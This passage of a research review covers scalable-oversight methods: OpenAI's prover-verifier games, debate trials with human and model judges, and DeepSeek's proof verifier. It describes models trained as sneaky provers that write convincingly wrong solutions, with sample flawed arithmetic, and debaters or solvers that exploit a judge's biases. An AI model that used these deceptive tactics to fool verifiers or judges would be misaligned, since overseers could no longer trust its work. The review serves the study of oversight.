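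More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, though the correlation was only −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked first of the 12 models for accuracy and 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways besides their rewards. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of training for correct answers than OpenAI's comparison of one model at different stages of training.

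### A verifier that is harder to fool

Within each round of checkability training, both roles steadily became more convincing. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, while the sneaky prover's eventually collapsed. Each round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Later rounds took more steps to reach that point.

The delay might have come from the two roles sharing one set of weights, rather than from the verifier, because learning to be helpful could interfere with learning to be sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers with no helpful role, using each of the three rewards, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds.

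An attacker with the signed or gated reward succeeded once 95% of its solutions were wrong and they scored as highly as correct helpful ones. An attacker with the convincingness-only reward succeeded once its accuracy fell below 20%.

Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, and so did verifiers pretrained with more compute. After the first round, no attacker managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

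In another test, the verifier picked the highest-scoring solution from a pool in which exactly half were correct. Pairs of verifiers and provers from later rounds did better. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer solutions instead of a better verifier.

The flaws that still went undetected became less obvious. In one first-round problem, a student spends three hours in total on three exams, with 45 minutes on one and twice as long on another. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

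In a later problem, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution's only error is working out 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gives each flatmate's share of the cost as $100 instead of $75.

On average, GPT-4 rated short portions of the later sneaky solutions as more valid than portions of earlier ones, but it still gave the worst portion of each later solution a very low rating. A stronger checker could apparently find flaws that the small verifier missed.

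These experiments show that the verifier became harder to fool. They don't establish that it is sound, because an attacker that trained for longer or searched differently might still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete.

The researchers tuned the mixture of solutions by checking whether a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size became more robust over the rounds. An increase in robustness at that size is therefore weaker evidence than the increases at other sizes, where they reused the same mixture without further tuning.

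### Too small or too large

Training behaved similarly with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. It failed when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size and when the two models were the same size.

With the smallest verifier, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One of their solutions to the problem about Shawna's father begins with several sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful concepts". It then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190 and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too limited to check the work, and then the prover can learn nothing useful from its scores.

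When the verifier was as large as the prover, the helpful prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. A verifier that can solve the problems on its own also has less need for a clear explanation, as the perfect classifier in Theorem 1 illustrates.

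The researchers can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case. But if the limits are real, the method works only while the gap in ability between the judge and the prover is small enough, and a verifier of fixed size would eventually fall too far behind as provers improved. Developers could enlarge the verifier along with the prover, but they couldn't scale up the people who are supposed to read the solutions.

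### The legibility tax

OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee read the final figures as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only baseline. If both accounts are right, the prover's accuracy started at about 40%.

Some of the 20-point loss may be due to how OpenAI ran the game. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with a sneaky prover that was learning to give wrong answers. Using separate models might avoid this. The helpful prover's accuracy was also higher in later rounds, so the size of the loss depends on when training stops.

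The prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same piece of text, with no separate space for rough work, so Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the legibility tax may be too high. They suggest using one model to find the answer and another to explain it, as Kim and Lee later did. Separating the two tasks would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, which might encourage that model to hide its intentions.

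All these figures come from one dataset of fairly easy problems with fairly standard solutions. They don't show how large the tax would be on research mathematics or a large program, where the quickest route to an answer might be much harder to explain.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tested their two-model game with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. It was the starting point for both the solver, which finds the answers, and the translator, which rewrites the solver's work. They froze the solver before training the translator and used a verifier about a fifth of the translator's size.

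In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer. It sees the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

The faithful role is awkward when the solver is wrong, because the verifier should not accept a good explanation of a wrong answer. In these cases, Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for scoring above average, but penalises it even more for scoring below average, so the translator still has some reason to make a wrong answer look plausible.

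After eight rounds, they tested the models on 1,024 new problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's method | 22.3% |

The solver's and translator's scores differ by one problem. That is a good result for faithfulness, but the translator only had to copy the answer, so the design almost guaranteed high accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the translator's proofs were easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

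One of the paper's examples gives some reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent over two days if borrowers took 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two numbers but skips the addition and answers 126. The faithful proof is short and tidy, but the reader still has to add the numbers to tell which answer is right.

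The 22.3% figure also doesn't reliably indicate the legibility tax in OpenAI's original method, because Kim and Lee used a different reinforcement-learning method and verifier loss, rescaled the scores, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped after round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover kept about a quarter of the accuracy gain, compared with half for OpenAI's.

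The translator also saw the solver's working, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its proof straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the tax. A useful follow-up would let the ordinary prover reason privately before explaining. If that removed the tax, one model could both solve the problems and explain the solutions.

### What the sneaky role adds

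Kirchner and colleagues also trained a single prover that they rewarded only for being convincing. This partly tests the sneaky role, because the prover was never told to deceive. They call the procedure iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it.

In each round, the prover trained until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Because wrong solutions could earn high scores, it learned to produce them without instructions to act as an adversary. The researchers then trained the next verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of the run.

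This also made verifiers more robust. Later provers generally took longer to go wrong, and verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. But these verifiers did not always become harder to fool when the attacker used the signed or gated reward. A small pilot with human judges found no clear improvement in legibility, though the pilot had design flaws.

A verifier can learn from an adversary without a separate sneaky role, but the role seems to give the developers more control. It supplies deliberately wrong solutions while the helpful prover continues to earn rewards for correct ones. When provers are rewarded only for being convincing, the same prover has to supply both kinds of solution, and by the end of a round most of its solutions are wrong.

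The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sneaky role, because it also removes the helpful prover's reward for correctness. A cleaner test would keep that reward, drop the sneaky role, and retrain the verifier on the helpful prover's natural mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues don't report such a run, so the helpful prover's solutions might have improved mainly because they had to satisfy a small verifier, and less because of the sneaky solutions.

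Another option is to stop the prover from adapting to the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes a method that trains a verifier for a fixed generator. The generator cannot learn the verifier's weaknesses, but it also never learns to write more clearly.

### Training the judge or giving it an opponent

OpenAI retrains its judge with labels, while in debate the judge hears from an opposing debater. Anthropic had already combined both methods in 2023, in experiments that Ansh Radhakrishnan describes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. He thanks Leike and McAleese, who later worked on OpenAI's game, among others for help and feedback.

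A judge had to answer questions about a passage that only two debaters could read. The debaters were copies of a model based on Claude 2. Each argued for one of two answers without seeing the other's argument, and software marked which of their quotations really came from the passage. A debater received a higher reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer, while the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

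On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first had not just learned to guess answers from the wording of the questions. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, which would have to happen for debate to work with more capable models.

Radhakrishnan's set-up has a lot in common with OpenAI's. Both train the judge on labels, and in both each side makes a single statement with no reply. The main differences are that his judge sees both sides, and that his debaters know more than the judge because they can read the passage, not because they are much larger models.

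In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. The debaters, which had 8 billion parameters, again argued about a hidden text, with two turns each. Training them to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant, which argued without an opponent, did not improve the judge's accuracy.

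They also varied what the judge saw. Averaged over different stages of training, its accuracy was:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing both sides, and very little came from their replies to each other, since debates with one turn and no replies were as useful as debates with two turns. This fits poorly with Irving and colleagues' idea that debate works because lies are hard to defend against refutation, although small debaters may just be bad at refuting.

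OpenAI's verifier is in the same position as the judge with one consultant, the setup that did worst in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments. But they never retrained their judge on the consultants' arguments, while OpenAI retrained its verifier in every round. Retraining, which requires labels, may have made up for the lack of an opponent.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained with an opponent but without labels, and they did not retrain the judge. Harri Edwards, a co-author of OpenAI's 2024 paper, also worked on this one. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

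When the judge's verdict was the only reward, the solver's scores kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, much as in OpenAI's convincingness-only run. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained from the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. In this debate setup, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

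The stability probably matters more than the two extra points. Without labels, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that remains safe if they train too long. Debate also trained the solver more slowly, with a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch. Slower training alone could delay the solver's exploitation of the judge, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

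The critic also caused problems in early runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier maths problems, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

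## Experiments with human judges

People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately after checkability training as before it. They were less accurate with solutions from a prover trained only for correct answers. OpenAI's main trial supports both findings but doesn't show whether the sneaky prover contributed to them. Debate has helped human judges in some trials and made no difference in others, and researchers disagree about which baseline it should be compared with.

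### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions to problems from the GSM test set. The contractors had 45 seconds to read each problem and solution and mark the solution true or false, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. If they ran out of time, they had to guess. OpenAI paid them for completing the work and never told them whether they had judged correctly. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, paid their judges more for correct answers.

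In a sample task, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, as much as a blue beetle or a green toad. The frog is 10 pounds lighter than a yellow snake and 20 pounds heavier than a red bird. The question is how much a 20-pound container would weigh with one of each animal inside. The solution finds each weight and adds six numbers in one long chain to get 260. It also includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad". The mathematics is correct, and contractors had instructions to concentrate on that and overlook clumsy language like this.

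For each problem, the researchers chose up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each version of the prover. The versions were the starting prover, the correctness-only prover after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The researchers left out about a third of the problems in each round because the prover's 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. The trial therefore provides no evidence about problems the prover never solves, where a reader would most need to notice an error. The researchers also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person, and allowed each person to work for at most four hours to limit the effects of practice and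 fatigue.

### Back to the starting level

Kirchner and colleagues present the results in charts without stating the percentages. The main chart's scale for human accuracy runs from about 65% to 85%, so the versions probably differ by no more than about 20 points. OpenAI said in its announcement that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. A fall in accuracy from 83% to 67% would fit both the chart and the announcement, though OpenAI gives neither number.

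The contractors also took longer to reach a correct verdict on the correctness-only prover's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that this prover couldn't solve reliably, which are the problems where its answers most need checking.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from one round to the next, and people needed less time to judge them correctly. By the end of training, its solutions were as legible as the starting prover's, and it solved many more problems. These results imply that the early rounds made solutions harder to judge and later rounds reversed this. Checkability training therefore ended with solutions that were easier to judge than those from its early rounds or from training for correct answers alone, but no easier than the starting model's.

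Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small verifier helped people at all. They had used the verifier partly as a stand-in for human readers, whose time is expensive, and the training did not reward the prover for being clear to a person.

The trial's accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but asked contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a solution because its working was unintelligible, even though its final answer was right, would have followed the instructions and still been marked wrong. This could account for some of the errors on the correctness-only prover's late solutions, which were largely unintelligible.

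The other limitation is that nobody in the main trial had to judge a solution by the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's wrong solutions were unintended mistakes. The trial therefore shows that people can still catch a helpful model's errors after checkability training, but not that they can catch errors meant to mislead them.

### The pilot and what depends on it

The only evidence on how people judge sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they had weeks of practice, and perhaps less patience, by the time they judged the last round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data and call the pilot potentially flawed.

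The contractors spotted a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but the share fell in later rounds. This decline is the only evidence for the claim that the sneaky prover's mistakes become harder for people to see. The paper's abstract places this claim next to the main trial's result without mentioning that the claim comes from a different and weaker study.

Practice should have made the contractors better at judging later rounds, so if their accuracy fell anyway, the true effect could be larger than the measured one. But fatigue could have caused the whole decline, and nobody can separate fatigue from the effect because the order of the rounds never varied.

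The pilot also included solutions from iterative goodharting, in which the prover earned its reward only by convincing the verifier. Human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. Fatigue could also have hidden a real improvement, and a study with 10 people could easily miss a modest one. The solutions came from the end of each round, when the prover was getting fewer than 20% of its training problems right. Solutions from an earlier version of the same prover might have been easier to follow. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack enough evidence that this kind of training helps people.

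The pilot also showed that the helpful prover's solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The human accuracy figures that support this come from the same 10 contractors.

The comparison between checkability training and iterative goodharting is the closest OpenAI came to testing on people whether the adversary makes solutions legible. People appeared to benefit only when the prover had a separate sneaky role, but that role may not explain the difference. The two results come from different contractors, with different time limits and a different order of presentation, and the two training runs differed in more than the sneaky role.

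### Two sides and the text to hand

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested the simplest form of debate, with one argument for each answer, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. People who knew a passage argued for a correct and an incorrect answer, but the arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole passage pick the correct one.

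*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) then added a round of replies. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer combines a quote about the ship's worry over damaging its passengers with the claim that this worry is typical of bounty hunters. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

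The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot. They had five minutes per judgement and could consult the passage. They could also decline to answer, and partway through the study the researchers changed the bonuses so that declining paid off unless a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. After the replies, the results were:

| What the judge saw besides the passage | Incentive to decline | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
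|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. This result is narrower than the title suggests, because judges in both conditions saw the quotations that the debaters had chosen to support each answer, and could look up anything else themselves. The single-turn study had already found that such quotations make judges more accurate. The comparison therefore measures what the debaters' prose adds to the quotations.

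### Judges who cannot see the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY and kept only questions that a single quotation was unlikely to settle. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. The 19 participants took turns judging and debating. They included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

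The judges could ask questions and end the debate when they liked. They gave a probability for each answer, and their score was:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

A judge who assigns 90% probability to the correct answer loses about 0.15 points, and one who assigns it 1% loses about 6.6. The judge loses only 0.05 points for each further round. The rule therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily and discourages judges from using extra rounds to uncover most of the story.

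For comparison, other sessions used consultancy. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge received as much text as in a debate.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
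| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The gap between the two human formats is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test assumes the sessions are independent, although the same people judged many of them. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over that time. The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and ran partial checks for them.

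The judges' scores were less encouraging than their accuracies. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, and the average judge beat that only in debates between people. In the other three formats, judges were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained from correct answers.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had every reason to quote that evidence. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of the mistakes. In a third of these mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing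 sides, before either debater could reply.

GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the correct one. This may be why debate gave no benefit with GPT-4, since an opponent can add little when the judge already recognizes that the argument is false.

Better debaters changed that result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which also used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers made models more persuasive by having them produce several arguments and keeping the best. With models as judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. In the human trials, some people read finished transcripts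 and others questioned the models themselves. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates. Julian Michael reports in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate again did better than consultancy. He also sees a problem with the trend for consultants, because the model acting as judge believed whatever the consultant argued about 90% of the time.

The three studies are fairly consistent. An opponent helps when the judge lacks information that the debaters have and somebody can lie competently. Parrish and colleagues' study did not meet the first condition, because its judges could look up the information, and GPT-4 did not meet the second, because its lies were weak. Persuasive models with exclusive access to a text meet both, but so far the evidence for this pattern comes almost entirely from one collection of stories.

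### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike people judging questions about an obscure science-fiction story, real judges often already have a view on the question. Two later trials used questions on which people start out mistaken.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, though people with mainstream views benefited more. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against what they already believed. With nobody to answer the consultant, many of them gave up correct views.

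Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 10 little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each limited to three turns of 100 words. The debaters had no private text to quote, so their advantage was what they knew and how well they argued.

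Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the correct answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. In the consultancy group, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but that test compares the debate judges with their own earlier answers, not with the consultancy group. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. At the end, the groups were only about nine points apart, and the debate judges' accuracy was not far above guessing.

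Voting helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges, which allows a comparison with OpenAI's use of a small model in place of human readers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate that helps people can therefore mislead a small model. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI trained its verifier with labels and Carro and colleagues did not train their judges. But the two results suggest that researchers need to test each method on people before assuming that a small model can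 stand in for them.

### What debate has to beat

In all the trials that favour debate, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025) objects to this comparison because most people who consult an AI system use what the paper calls open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and defends it. Since current models are often right, open consultancy is much harder to beat. In two studies with human judges, the groups that received extra help did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. The paper also reports that no published trial with human judges and a modern frontier model had yet shown an advantage over open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' later trial does not test for one, because they too assigned the consultant its answer.

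Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model has learned to argue for false answers whenever the evaluator can't tell. Comparing debate with open consultancy tests whether debate would help someone who uses a mostly honest model today, while comparing it with forced consultancy tests whether debate would protect someone from a model that lies. A method could fail the first test and still be useful for the second purpose. But showing that debate beats an adviser who lies half the time gives no reason to use it with an adviser who seldom lies.

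In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue that the experiments on debate don't carry over to other forms of oversight, and propose measuring how much better a truthful model scores than a deceptive one. Researchers could use this measure to compare debate with OpenAI's game. They could ask people to score the helpful prover's correct solutions and the sneaky prover's wrong ones, then do the same for honest and dishonest debaters. The main trial doesn't allow this calculation because it left out the sneaky prover.

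### Why the results have no common scale

It is tempting to set the 84% from human debates beside the accuracies on OpenAI's chart and ask which method works better. The trials differ in too many ways for that:

| Trial | What the judge read | Limit | What made judging hard | Who wrote the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, main trial | One solution | 45 seconds | Lack of time | A model trying to be correct |
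| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Both sides and the passage | 5 minutes | A long passage and little time | People trying to mislead |
| Michael and colleagues | Both sides and some quotations | About 1,000 words on average | No access to the story | People or GPT-4 trying to mislead |
| Carro and colleagues | Both sides | 600 words | Lack of knowledge | A model told to defend a false claim |

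Kirchner and colleagues consider their setting less artificial than QuALITY, because the prover is more capable than the verifier and has no secret text. That gap in capability exists between the two models, but hardly between the prover and the contractors, who were adults checking grade-school arithmetic. Most of them could probably have solved the problems themselves with a pencil and a few minutes. The time limit made them weak judges, so the trial measures how quickly people can check a solution more than whether they can check work beyond their ability.

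The judges in Michael and colleagues' trial were weak because they didn't know what happened in the story, and more time would not have let them find out. This resembles supervising a model that knows things its supervisor doesn't, but the debaters could always settle a dispute by quoting the text. An AI system that defends an economic policy or a new theorem has no such text to quote. Michael's talk describes reading comprehension as a stand-in for trials in which a non-expert tries to reach an expert's level, which are difficult to set up and repeat.

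OpenAI's trial also compared solutions from different models in the same format, whereas the debate trials mostly compared different formats with the same arguers. To find out whether a person gains more from a clear solution or from an opponent, researchers would have to vary both the model and the format on the same problems, for example by showing some people the helpful prover's solution alone and others the helpful and sneaky solutions together. No published trial has done this, although Kirchner and colleagues call for more systematic work on what kind of assistance helps people judge a large model's solutions.

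### How reliable the answers should be

Beth Barnes doubts that beating a baseline is the right goal. In OpenAI's debate trials, she and her colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. She has since argued that newer trials should aim for a similar standard and use well-informed, well-trained judges who study each question in depth. A trial designed to detect a significant improvement needs many judgements, which leaves fewer resources for each one and tends to make them shallow.

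The arithmetic supports her. Researchers need about 1,100 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 45 seconds each, the 2,200 judgements take less than 28 hours. At an hour each, about as long as motivated judges spent on each OpenAI debate, they take 2,200 hours. Short stories and grade-school maths problems are convenient for large trials, but they rarely allow the long arguments with hidden flaws that Barnes and Christiano could not deal with.

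Judges' average accuracy was below 90% in all of these trials. Khan and colleagues' judges came closest, at 88%. Michael and colleagues' judges averaged 84% in debates between people, and the better half were each right at least 90% of the time. The researchers estimate that flaws in the questions limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5%. Their judges' confidence only partly predicted accuracy. Verdicts held with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' trial, judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for only about a quarter of their judgements, and 75% of those were right.

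However, a high standard can't replace a baseline. If people checked grade-school solutions with 95% accuracy after ten minutes, that might reflect only how easy the problems are, not how the solutions were written. The standard is informative only on questions that the judges would often get wrong on their own, so researchers also have to measure how often they do.

Barnes's standard matters most if developers use the judge's verdicts to train a model. A judge who is 84% accurate may greatly help someone who wants a second opinion on one question. But in training, a model can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that win, so it will tend to find the cases the judge gets wrong. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy their student debaters never discovered. They think finding it may require AI debaters trained much harder to win.

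## What became of the method after July 2024

By late August 2024, four of the six people who wrote the prover–verifier paper had left OpenAI. No public evidence shows that the company used the game to train any later model. OpenAI's safeguards now include reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which conflicts with how the 2024 game trained its prover. Research on debate continued elsewhere, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

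### Where the authors went

Leike, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left before the paper came out. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, also lists Jeffrey Wu, John Schulman and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the two lead authors, among the departures. Kirchner and colleagues had thanked Wu for technical advice and Schulman for comments on a draft. OpenAI therefore lost most of the people who knew the project well.

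Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on long-term safety remained. He said some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and no longer worked there, but if he was right, a lack of later papers is weak evidence that the research stopped.

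Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on scalable oversight. Edwards, his co-author on the 2024 paper, worked on the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which trained models by debate. In that training, an opponent provided some of the supervision that had come from labels at OpenAI.

### The trail at OpenAI

Kirchner and colleagues had proposed applying the method to harder mathematics and programming, training with few or no labels, and using a separate model to explain solutions. They also suggested that the sneaky prover could supply flawed work for training critique models.

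Researchers elsewhere took up some of these ideas. Kim and Lee separated the explanation from the answer, and Kenton and colleagues trained without labels on competition-style problems. There is no public sign that OpenAI extended the game itself, though it may have done similar work privately.

OpenAI's later accounts of its safeguards are too general to show whether it uses the prover–verifier game. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an environment that restricts what it can reach), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. A model trained with a verifier could count as part of the alignment layer.

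### The "universal verifier"

In the summer of 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI. They linked it to GPT-5 and to the experimental model that reached a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In these accounts, one language model looks things up in various sources to check and grade another's answers. Such a grader would let OpenAI use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can confirm the answer.

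Like the 2024 verifier, the universal verifier reads a model's work and produces a score that can serve as a reward. But OpenAI made the 2024 verifier much weaker than the prover so that the prover would have to write solutions a limited reader could follow. A grader that can search for information depends less on a clear explanation. In OpenAI's experiments, the prover's solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. A powerful universal verifier might therefore make answers more accurate without making them more legible.

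The accounts also don't describe a model rewarded for fooling the verifier. Without one, the method would be closer to ordinary training against a learned grader, which was common well before 2024. Some readers instead compared the universal verifier with prover–estimator debate, because both involve a model that judges how likely something is to be correct. The accounts are too general to show whether OpenAI used prover–verifier games, debate, or neither. The connection to the 2024 paper therefore remains a guess, based on the word "verifier" and the fact that both came from OpenAI.

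### Proof checkers without a sneaky prover

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a more detailed example in November 2025. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained a verifier to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, list its problems, and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier first learned from proofs graded by human experts. Another model then checked whether the listed problems were real, because the verifier could otherwise reach the right score by inventing a fault.

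DeepSeek uses the verifier's scores to reward a model that writes proofs. That model also has to grade its own proofs, and it gets a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for claiming that a faulty proof is correct. As the model's proofs get harder to check, DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each one and uses the combined results to label new training examples.

DeepSeek's method and OpenAI's game both use a stronger prover's work to improve the verifier. But DeepSeek's method does not reward any model for writing a convincing wrong proof, so the verifier learns from mistakes in the prover's attempts at correct proofs. It also does not use a deliberately weak verifier, since the verifier and the prover come from the same base model. The design therefore does little to make proofs easier for people to follow, except where a clearer proof receives a higher score.

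The two methods also define a correct solution differently. OpenAI's labels cover only the final answer, while DeepSeek's verifier has to judge the whole argument because many proofs have no final answer to compare with a label.

DeepSeek's success suggests that developers can train useful proof checkers without a sneaky prover. It doesn't show that a sneaky prover would add nothing. Testing that would require training two verifiers on the same problems, one with deliberately misleading proofs and one without. The similarity also isn't good evidence that DeepSeek borrowed from OpenAI, because any developer who wants to reward proofs automatically needs some way to check them.

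### Readable reasoning and revealing reasoning

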